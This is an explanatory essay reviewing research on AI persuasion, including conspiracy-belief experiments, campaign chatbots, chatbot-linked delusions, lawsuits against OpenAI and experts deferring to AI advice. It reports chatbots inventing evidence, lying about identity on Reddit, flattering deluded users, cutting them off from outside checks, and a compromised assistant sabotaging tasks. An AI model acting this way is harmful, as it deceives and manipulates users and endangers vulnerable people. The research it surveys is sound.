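Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether AI can change firmly held beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and Linch notes that the effect was still there two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that such conversations also worked soon after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk and the first attempt to assassinate Trump, when there was little evidence for an AI to use in reply. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second.

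The same technique can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points, so its safeguards made little difference.

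One participant began 49% sure that the government uses chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99% sure. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

The first half of this case is about as close as an experiment has come to one-shotting somebody. Such jumps were unusual but not extremely rare. In the first experiment, 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards a conspiracy theory when the AI argued for it, and 16% moved at least that far away when the AI argued against it. The experiment had no control group that talked about something else, so a few of these people might have changed their answers anyway. They had also chosen a theory they were already unsure about, and someone who starts at 49 needs less persuading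 than someone who starts at 5.

The second half is evidence against the idea that these beliefs are hard to undo, at least when they are only a few minutes old. On average, people believed the theory less after the correction than they had at the start. But outside the laboratory, nobody corrects the AI's false claims right after the conversation. The researchers had to do so for ethical reasons, so they could not find out how long the new beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

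The result depended heavily on the model. In a later experiment, researchers explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when arguing for conspiracies to 4.6 points, but made little difference to how well it argued against them.

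Even the models that raised belief the most had little effect on what people said they would post about the theory on social media. An AI that argued against a theory had a much larger effect. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation is at stake, which would slow the spread of false beliefs from people an AI convinces to their friends.

### Getting people to listen

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers focus too much on how much a message persuades each person and too little on how many people see it.

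Suppose a campaign sends text messages to 100,000 voters, and 2% of them talk to its chatbot long enough for it to move them by 13 points. Averaged over everyone the campaign contacted, the effect is:

0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points

An AI twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.52 points. Getting 20% of voters to talk to the same AI would raise it to 2.6 points. That is a larger gain, but it may also be much harder to achieve, because experimenters pay people to stay in the conversation, while a campaign has to rely on voters' curiosity.

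*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this problem by including the cost of getting voters to receive a message as well as accept it. It estimates that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. That makes AI cheaper by about half at most, and a low price per voter doesn't help a campaign that has run out of people willing to chat. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that traditional methods still reach large numbers of people more easily. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is harder.

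People may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them, through a human or a chatbot, about an issue they cared about. The costs in its title are penalties for trying to persuade and for using AI.

The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience, but the eight-week experiment suggests that they get few natural chances to bring up politics. Sellers are better placed to persuade people than campaigns or political manipulators are, because the customer starts the conversation and asks for a recommendation. If AI persuasion becomes common in daily life, it will probably appear in shopping first.

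### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI to talk to voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number experimented with chatbots that could hold thousands of text conversations a day. The chatbots recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

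Other campaigns tried to influence the chatbots that voters were already using. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system for this and so is likely to be enthusiastic about it. The approach avoids much of the attention problem, because a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate wants to hear the answer.

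This is evidence that campaigns used the technology, but there is no known measurement of how many votes it changed. Election results can't settle the question, because a candidate who used a chatbot may have won or lost for other reasons. A campaign could find out more by choosing at random which voters its chatbot contacts. Public records would then show whether those voters turned out at a higher rate than the rest, but not whom they voted for.

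Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published two weeks after the election, and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models are superhuman persuaders, their effects should be visible by now. This is a reasonable challenge to the strongest claims, but it is weaker against modest ones, because a half-point effect could change the result of a close race without anybody noticing, and an intelligence agency would try to keep its successes secret.

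### Is AI as good as a professional?

In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Linch tries to place today's AI on a four-level scale of persuasiveness. The first level is an average person, and the second is an average professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. The fourth is persuasion that is clearly better than the best humans in several important ways.

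Linch puts current AI between the first two levels, below the average professional, even though AI has beaten professional canvassers in experiments. One reason is that Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. The experiments leave out some of this work, such as getting a stranger at the door to listen. The other reason is Linch's impression that AI's effects in the world are smaller and rarer than professional skill would produce. Linch gives this impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

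AI's low visible impact so far may be weak evidence that it persuades badly, because few people may have seriously tried to use it for persuasion yet. The midterm campaigns were still experimenting with it.

In one case in Linch's essay, however, an AI ranked higher on a real forum than in a test. In an internal OpenAI test, raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of those by people on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts powered by GPT-4o on the forum itself, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile. The forum's users had come to hear opposing arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention. It also lied about its identity, posing in different conversations as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Experiments that ban such lies may underestimate how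 well a dishonest operator could persuade people who are willing to listen.

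## Have chatbots already taken hold of people's minds?

Some people have become deluded while using chatbots, including a few with no history of mental illness. But most known cases developed over weeks or months of heavy use, and in a large American hospital study the chatbot usually made an existing problem worse. These cases are the closest thing yet to the prediction that a single exposure will leave someone with a lasting belief that others can't argue them out of, though they fit the part about a lasting belief much better than the part about a single exposure.

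### Eight weeks and a master's thesis

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He started asking it for advice on self-development, then moved on to deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT kept reinforcing these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

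He went into a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though staff gave him sedatives against his will. The delusions faded after he left, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Doctors found no drug use or physical illness that might explain the episode, so this is a fairly strong case for a chatbot's involvement. But it doesn't prove that the man would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Bipolar disorder often begins in the twenties, and people becoming manic tend to write and talk a lot, so his heavy use may have been partly a symptom.

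Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. He was evidently already taking some, and ketamine can cause psychotic symptoms by itself.

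In other case reports, the other possible causes are even more obvious. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became increasingly disturbed over one week. Drugs had brought on his mania, and a chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, starting three months before she went to hospital. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians, but she also had a fever and had not been sleeping, so a physical illness may have contributed.

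The order of events is clearer for a 19-year-old man described in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026). He already had a diagnosis of psychosis and was on medication when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have hindered his recovery.

### Causing a delusion, feeding it or appearing in it

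"AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases like these, not a diagnosis. Doctors diagnose the underlying illness, such as mania or schizophrenia, whether or not the patient used a chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Delusions are only one possible symptom, but many of the people in news stories about AI psychosis had no others. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the term "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

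The popular name also suggests that AI caused the illness, when AI may only be part of what the patient believes. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have been working the latest technology into their delusions for more than a century. An account from 1919 describes an "influencing machine" with invisible wires connected to the patient's bed. Someone today who believes that a neural network is controlling them may never have used one.

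Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried to separate these possibilities. They searched its records for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", and three raters then read the notes of patients with psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an early version of the study, reports that 73 patients met the study's criteria. The raters judged that 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

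For every patient whose psychosis seemed linked to a chatbot, another only had delusions about AI. Counting both groups together would double the apparent number of chatbot-linked cases.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases linked to chatbots and was the object of the delusion in another 21%. That leaves at most four patients in whom it could have been the main trigger of new symptoms.

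About 61% of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. This could mean that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, or that people turn to chatbots because they are already becoming ill. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offers the second explanation, saying that people in the early stages of psychosis are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers". It is hard to tell from the records which explanation is right, because early symptoms are often subtle and a doctor may not have written down whether they began before the chatbot use. The raters also used a scale that nobody has clinically validated.

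Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model became known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth. The timing is only weak evidence that sycophancy makes delusions worse, because chatbot use was also rising and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about it.

### How common is it?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, which gives:

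800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

This is the widest estimate available, but it doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder together affect a little under 1% of people worldwide. If they are equally common among ChatGPT's users, several million users have one of them, and some of those users will be unwell in any given week for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

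Detecting the signs automatically is also difficult. When Moore and colleagues used an AI to search chat logs for users' violent thoughts, it flagged 133 messages, but human reviewers agreed with only 82 of those flags. Small errors matter a lot when a company is looking for something that affects fewer than one user in a thousand.

The newer Vanderbilt study found a much lower rate, but it measured something different. It identified 28 cases among 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, or about one patient in 7,700. This is probably an undercount, because the search could only find patients whose doctors had mentioned AI in their notes. The study also doesn't cover people who never sought treatment.

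Other counts can't be used to calculate a rate for chatbot users. A study of psychiatrists' notes in Denmark found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, not always by feeding delusions. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusions or similar spirals by the time they wrote, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. The numbered "cases" in the review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* include an expert letter and another review, so they are not a count of patients.

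AI-associated delusions therefore appear to be rare among chatbot users, but a rare harm can still affect many people when a product is this popular. As Sam Altman wrote, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

### How an idea grows in a chat

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. The researchers found these people through a survey, a support group, word of mouth and journalists, and left out chat logs with no sign of delusions. The study therefore shows what happens in these conversations, but not how common they are. An AI classified most of the messages, and it agreed only moderately well with human readers.

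The delusions often grew out of ordinary conversations. One person wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another began by discussing physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

At first the user offers an idea, and the chatbot agrees and exaggerates it. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% described the user or their ideas as hugely significant. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this a "huge potential angle" in AI research and philosophy. If the user returns with a bolder version, the chatbot can praise that too.

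The idea can then carry over from one conversation to the next, because many chatbots can draw on earlier sessions. Some users helped them do this. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot said this had led to "emergent behavior", which made the user's own effort to preserve the character look like evidence that it was alive.

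Meanwhile, the user loses outside checks on what the chatbot says. One user showed the chatbot articles and comments from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others were trying to suppress. After that, the user could see a worried friend's objections as part of the cover-up.

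After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average as after other messages. This suggests that affection keeps people talking, but it is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to declare love.

Chatbots are sycophantic partly because companies train them on users' feedback, and users tend to approve of replies that agree with them. Chatbots can also invent supporting evidence without being asked to. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these two faults are most harmful when the user is already vulnerable and uses the chatbot intensively. That would explain why so many people can use the same chatbot without becoming deluded.

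The problem has not entirely gone away in newer models. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested, including GPT-5, often gave unsuitable replies. Tests such as *DelusionEval* (2026) measure how chatbots behave in longer exchanges.

### A rational person and a flattering chatbot

To test whether users' poor reasoning is to blame, Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of someone who reasons perfectly, revising her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She is trying to work out whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts out believing there is a 50% chance that they are.

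In each round she says which way she is leaning, and the chatbot replies with a fact. Some facts are misleading. Even though vaccines are safe, two facts in five sound alarming, such as a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. If vaccines were dangerous, three in five would. An alarming fact is therefore stronger evidence for danger than for safety, by a factor of:

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

She starts with 1-to-1 odds that vaccines are dangerous. Each alarming fact multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. One alarming fact raises her belief from 50% to 60%, three in a row raise it to 77%, and twelve raise it past 99%, the researchers' threshold for a "catastrophic" delusional spiral.

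An impartial chatbot would choose its facts at random. Three in five would be reassuring, and she would almost certainly get closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot chooses whichever fact best supports what she has just said. Suppose it never lies and has two true facts to choose from in each round. The chance that at least one of them is alarming is:

1 − (3/5)² = 64%

So while she voices doubts about vaccines, nearly two-thirds of the facts she hears are alarming, although only two-fifths of the facts in the world are. This makes her more worried, so she voices her doubts more often and hears even more alarming facts.

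The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered the user and could make facts up, half the users became sure that vaccines were dangerous. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common, and so did warning the user that it might be flattering her, but even both measures together didn't solve the problem. When the user knew about the flattery, a chatbot restricted to true facts misled her more often than one that could invent them, probably because selective use of facts is harder to spot than lying.

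This poses a problem for Hugo Mercier's view that people are good at checking what others tell them. The chatbot sometimes fools even the model's warned user, who is as vigilant as anyone could be. Among real users, Torres and Allan Brooks (who believed he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics) both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept spiralling.

The chatbot in the model is not built to persuade anyone. It would have supplied reassuring facts just as readily if the user had leaned towards safety in the early rounds. A chatbot could therefore lead someone into a delusion by continuing to agree with them, even if it was not super persuasive. This is close to the accidental persuasion that worries Altman.

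But the model starts with someone who already thinks the false belief is as likely true as false, and who has no other source of information. A man who began by giving his theory of gravity a one-in-a-million chance of being right would need 46 supporting replies in a row to reach 99%, instead of 12. In the model he would also hardly ever bring the theory up, so the chatbot would have few chances to praise it. The model therefore explains how a chatbot can inflate a suspicion better than it explains where the suspicion comes from. That fits the Vanderbilt records, in which chatbots mostly amplified existing symptoms.

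### Did anyone lose their mind in one conversation?

None of these cases clearly happened all at once. The thesis writer's illness developed over eight weeks, Torres's beliefs developed over weeks, and the girl's messages went back three months. The man whose behaviour deteriorated in a week had also taken drugs. Psychiatric News gives no onset times for the Vanderbilt patients.

Eleven of the 19 chat logs had dates, and they covered between 346 and 1,006 days. These periods measure how long people used chatbots, not how long their beliefs took to form. The largest log contained 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day, counting both the user's and the chatbot's. Five people submitted only one conversation each, and the shortest of those had 125 messages.

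A belief could still take hold quickly. Doctors usually first meet a patient in a crisis, which may be long after the belief formed. If a chatbot told someone on the first evening that he had overturned physics, that reply might have caused everything that followed. Researchers could check for this by finding the first message in which each user expressed the belief.

One conversation can change beliefs substantially, as it did for the participant whom GPT-4o convinced about chemtrails, but a second conversation undid that change. A delusion is much harder to correct, perhaps because weeks of agreement from a chatbot turn a sudden conviction into a fixed belief.

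Musk's word "persuasive" also doesn't quite fit these cases, because in many of them the user came up with the first version of the idea and the chatbot encouraged it. Still, people in this state can seriously harm themselves, even if the belief would eventually have faded. One of the 19 users studied by Moore and colleagues died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

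On 14 October 2026, five days before Musk's post, eight US states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main claim is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent.

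Arizona alleges in its suit that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The alleged behavior resembles the loss of outside checks.

These are allegations, and the states might be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's delusion. They are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so their case depends largely on what OpenAI told the public.

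Some private lawsuits claim directly that chatbots caused harm. Fortune (2025) covered seven filed in November 2025, which allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. A month later, the heirs of an 83-year-old in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft over a murder-suicide. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports the claim that delusions caused by ChatGPT led a former tech worker to commit the murder-suicide.

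In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Texas followed on 23 October, four days after Musk's post. Klibanoff points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI.

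OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. In the statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company conceded that no system can be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The allegations may all predate the teen version OpenAI introduced in August, though the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended. Most of OpenAI's reply concerns children, but Torres and the man with the plan to save Europe from tariffs were adults.

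## Would someone like Musk be harder to persuade?

Someone like Musk would probably be harder to persuade than most people on subjects he knows well, but he would not be immune. In most studies, expertise reduces the influence of bad AI advice without removing it. No known experiment has tested billionaires or the heads of AI companies, so the evidence comes from other people, including doctors and engineers.

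"I might be one of them" is an unusual thing to say, because most people expect persuasion to work on somebody else.

### Persuasion happens to other people

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this pattern in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He proposed that people who see a persuasive message in the mass media generally expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that this expectation can itself have consequences. For example, a man who fears that an advertisement will influence his neighbours might campaign to ban it, even if it has persuaded nobody.

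*Understanding the Third-Person Perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) combined 106 studies and found a gap between how much people think the media influences others and how much they think it influences them, whatever procedure the researchers used. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* (1991) describes surveys of two Midwestern cities in which almost 90% of people thought the media influenced them less than it influenced others. At most half of any group can be less easily influenced than its typical member. The gap was wider among people with more education, mainly because they thought others were even more easily influenced.

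These surveys don't show which judgement is wrong. People may underestimate how easily they themselves are persuaded, or they may overestimate how easily others are, as Hugo Mercier's view of gullibility would suggest. If the mistake is mostly about others, there is reason to be wary of the first half of Musk's post, about "many people".

Psychologists have found a similar gap in how people see their own reasoning. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In another experiment, people thought a peer's flattering explanation of a test score was biased, but saw no bias in their own similar explanation. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 969 people and again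 found a large gap.

Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the bias blind spot. A 2012 paper by West, Meserve and Stanovich found that the blind spot was, if anything, larger among people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability. *The New Yorker* covered the paper under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this misrepresents the paper, which also says that most biases are less common among more able people. Clever people may therefore reason better than average but still overestimate their advantage.

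Research on AI is mixed. In a survey of 1,004 Americans, *I See a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) found that people thought they used ChatGPT more critically than others did. The size of the gap depended on how much they believed they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. But in Fu and Li's *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (2026), 726 respondents recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influenced them too. Musk's admission is closer to those answers than to Davison's pattern.

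Admitting a weakness may do little to protect against it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but had no clear effect on how right they felt after taking its advice. One possible explanation in the paper is that people applied the warning to everyone except themselves. If so, someone who sincerely expects to be vulnerable might benefit more from a warning, but the study did not test that.

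### Knowledge, reasoning and trust

In the 2026 contest with human experts, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI led in nearly every subgroup and that, of the 14 traits tested, only knowledge of the issue and initial opinion clearly changed the size of the lead.

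A smaller lead over a debater doesn't mean that the AI had less effect. Suppose an AI moves a poorly informed woman by 13 points and a debater moves her by 6, a lead of 7. If the AI also moves her well-informed brother by 13 points but the debater moves him by 7.6, the lead shrinks to 5.4, even though the AI has influenced him as much as her. The lead would also be 5.4 if the AI moved him by 10 points and the debater by 4.6. In that case he would be harder for the AI to persuade, though still far from immune.

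The knowledge that mattered was also specific to the issue. An engineer who knows a lot about rocket fuel may know very little about rent controls.

How people think seems to matter too. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked people questions and let them consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. People working alone got about 46% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with access to the AI got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Access to the AI also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the pattern.

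Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". It was less common among people with high fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting an AI's arguments.

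Their results suggest that confidence makes people harder to persuade mainly when they are right. The researchers estimate that an AI could talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% sure of it, and still 60% if they were 90% sure. Confidence made less difference among people who started with the wrong answer.

Several studies have found that people who trust AI more tend to be easier to influence. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries that stressed benefits were more persuasive to people who trusted AI in general. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that people with more trust complied more often with a manipulative chatbot and were less aware of the manipulation. But the correlation between trust and compliance was only 0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in compliance.

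The evidence on education and expertise is a little more encouraging. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested misleading AI explanations and found more resistance among people with graduate education and among older users. Both groups relied more on what they already knew. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who rated their own expertise highly moved less towards an AI's advice, even though they reported more moral trust in it. These are also correlations, and people with graduate degrees differ from others in many ways besides education.

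Nothing in this research suggests that wealth or fame protects anyone, and a persuader has more reason to single out powerful people.

### Experts who followed bad advice

Some of the clearest evidence on experts comes from radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

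| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested a wrong rating, the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the beginners to resist it, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The AI didn't need eloquence to mislead them, since it only suggested a category. The study was small and the system was simulated, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

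Other medical studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice, and notes that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with a wrong answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians deferred to a language model even when it was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an AI's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. The specialists may have trusted their own judgement more, or the AI may have told them nothing new.

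Technical knowledge of computers doesn't always help. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an AI assistant that an attacker had secretly compromised. About three-quarters felt confident that they could spot AI risks, but fewer than one in ten noticed anything wrong. Technical experts often did worse than other participants, apparently because they focused on how the assistant was working and trusted that over what it produced. The study tested sabotage rather than persuasion, but it is a reason not to assume that people who build technology are the hardest to fool with it.

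Osmani (2026), a software engineer, describes a related change in the profession. In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani distinguishes between delegating a task to AI while "still owning the answer" and reaching a point where there seems to be nothing left to check, and writes that most engineers are crossing that line "without noticing". This is one engineer's impression, and it describes people handing over their judgement gradually.

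### Leaders and an adviser who is usually right

A leader might follow an AI because it has a good record, like the user of Beth Barnes's reliable assistant. For example, a minister might ask an AI to summarise a long report and find the summary accurate. She might then ask it to compare two budgets, and its forecast might turn out better than her department's. A year later, it might be reading her documents before she does, summarising her meetings and recommending whom to promote. If it then advised her to distrust a particular official, she would have good reasons to listen, even if it weren't especially eloquent.

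People who worry about this argue that such an AI would have more influence than any human adviser. It would be useful on almost every subject, and much of the leader's information would reach her through it. She would also be under pressure to keep using it, because leaders who followed good AI advice would do better than rivals who ignored it.

The reply is that leaders already depend on advisers whom they can't fully check. A general may exaggerate a military threat, and an economist may have political preferences. Politicians sometimes trust such people too much and sometimes too little, but this has not destroyed democracy. On this view, an AI adviser's influence would be similarly limited unless events became too fast or too complicated for leaders to follow the reasoning at all. AI companies would probably also restrict their models' answers on the most important questions.

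The comparison is fair for today's AI, but it depends on the leader having somebody else to ask. A minister who doubts one economist can call another, who has different interests and would be glad to find a mistake. If both economists and the minister's own staff put the question to the same model, the three opinions she hears will all come from one source. A human adviser also reaches only a few leaders, while one model could advise hundreds.

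Jones and colleagues found some evidence that a good record matters more for an AI than for a human adviser. In one of their experiments, people discussed four questions with an adviser and saw the correct answer after each. On a fifth question, 90% accepted GPT-5's answer if it had been right all four times, compared with 55% if it had been right only twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the human advisers were ordinary participants who often couldn't explain why an answer was right. A professional adviser would probably gain more from a good record.

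In another experiment, the AI ended by arguing against an answer the person had given confidently and correctly. When the AI had been right the previous four times, 67% of people gave up their correct answer, compared with 25% when it stated its answer without any conversation. An AI with a good record can therefore lead people into a mistake, and does so much more often when it can explain and argue.

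Seeing the correct answers allowed people to protect themselves. After the AI had given four wrong answers in a row, it convinced only 21% of people who had seen the correct answers, compared with 48% of those who hadn't. That 48% was about the same as for an AI that had always been right. Even people who realised that an AI was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

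Leaders seldom get feedback that clear. The effects of building a factory or imposing a tariff may take years to appear, and by then a recession or a competitor may also have affected the result. Someone in Musk's position can afford excellent human advisers, but even they can't know how the decision he didn't make would have turned out.

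## What do Musk's own Grok products do to people's beliefs?

Grok can make people's beliefs more accurate when it checks facts on X, and in experiments it has usually been less persuasive than its strongest rivals. But in a test of how chatbots respond to deluded users, it endorsed their delusions far more often than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic did. xAI can also change what Grok tells all its users at once, and one such change in July 2025 led Grok to post antisemitic messages, for which xAI publicly apologized.

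### "Hire" Grok

中华网's article reported Musk's warning alongside two promotions for Grok from the same day. iPhone owners could now talk to Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, by pressing a button on the side of the phone. Musk had also posted a recommendation that translates back from the Chinese as "Hire Grok today, you'll never regret it".

The timing is roughly right. Blake's *Grok Bot Now Works With the iPhone Action Button* (2026) reported the new feature at 19:03 UTC on 19 October, about twelve and a half hours after the warning. 中华网 gives no time for the "hire" post. But the article wrongly suggests that Grok Bot had only just reached the iPhone. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) shows that it had been available there since 11 August, so only the Action Button support was new.

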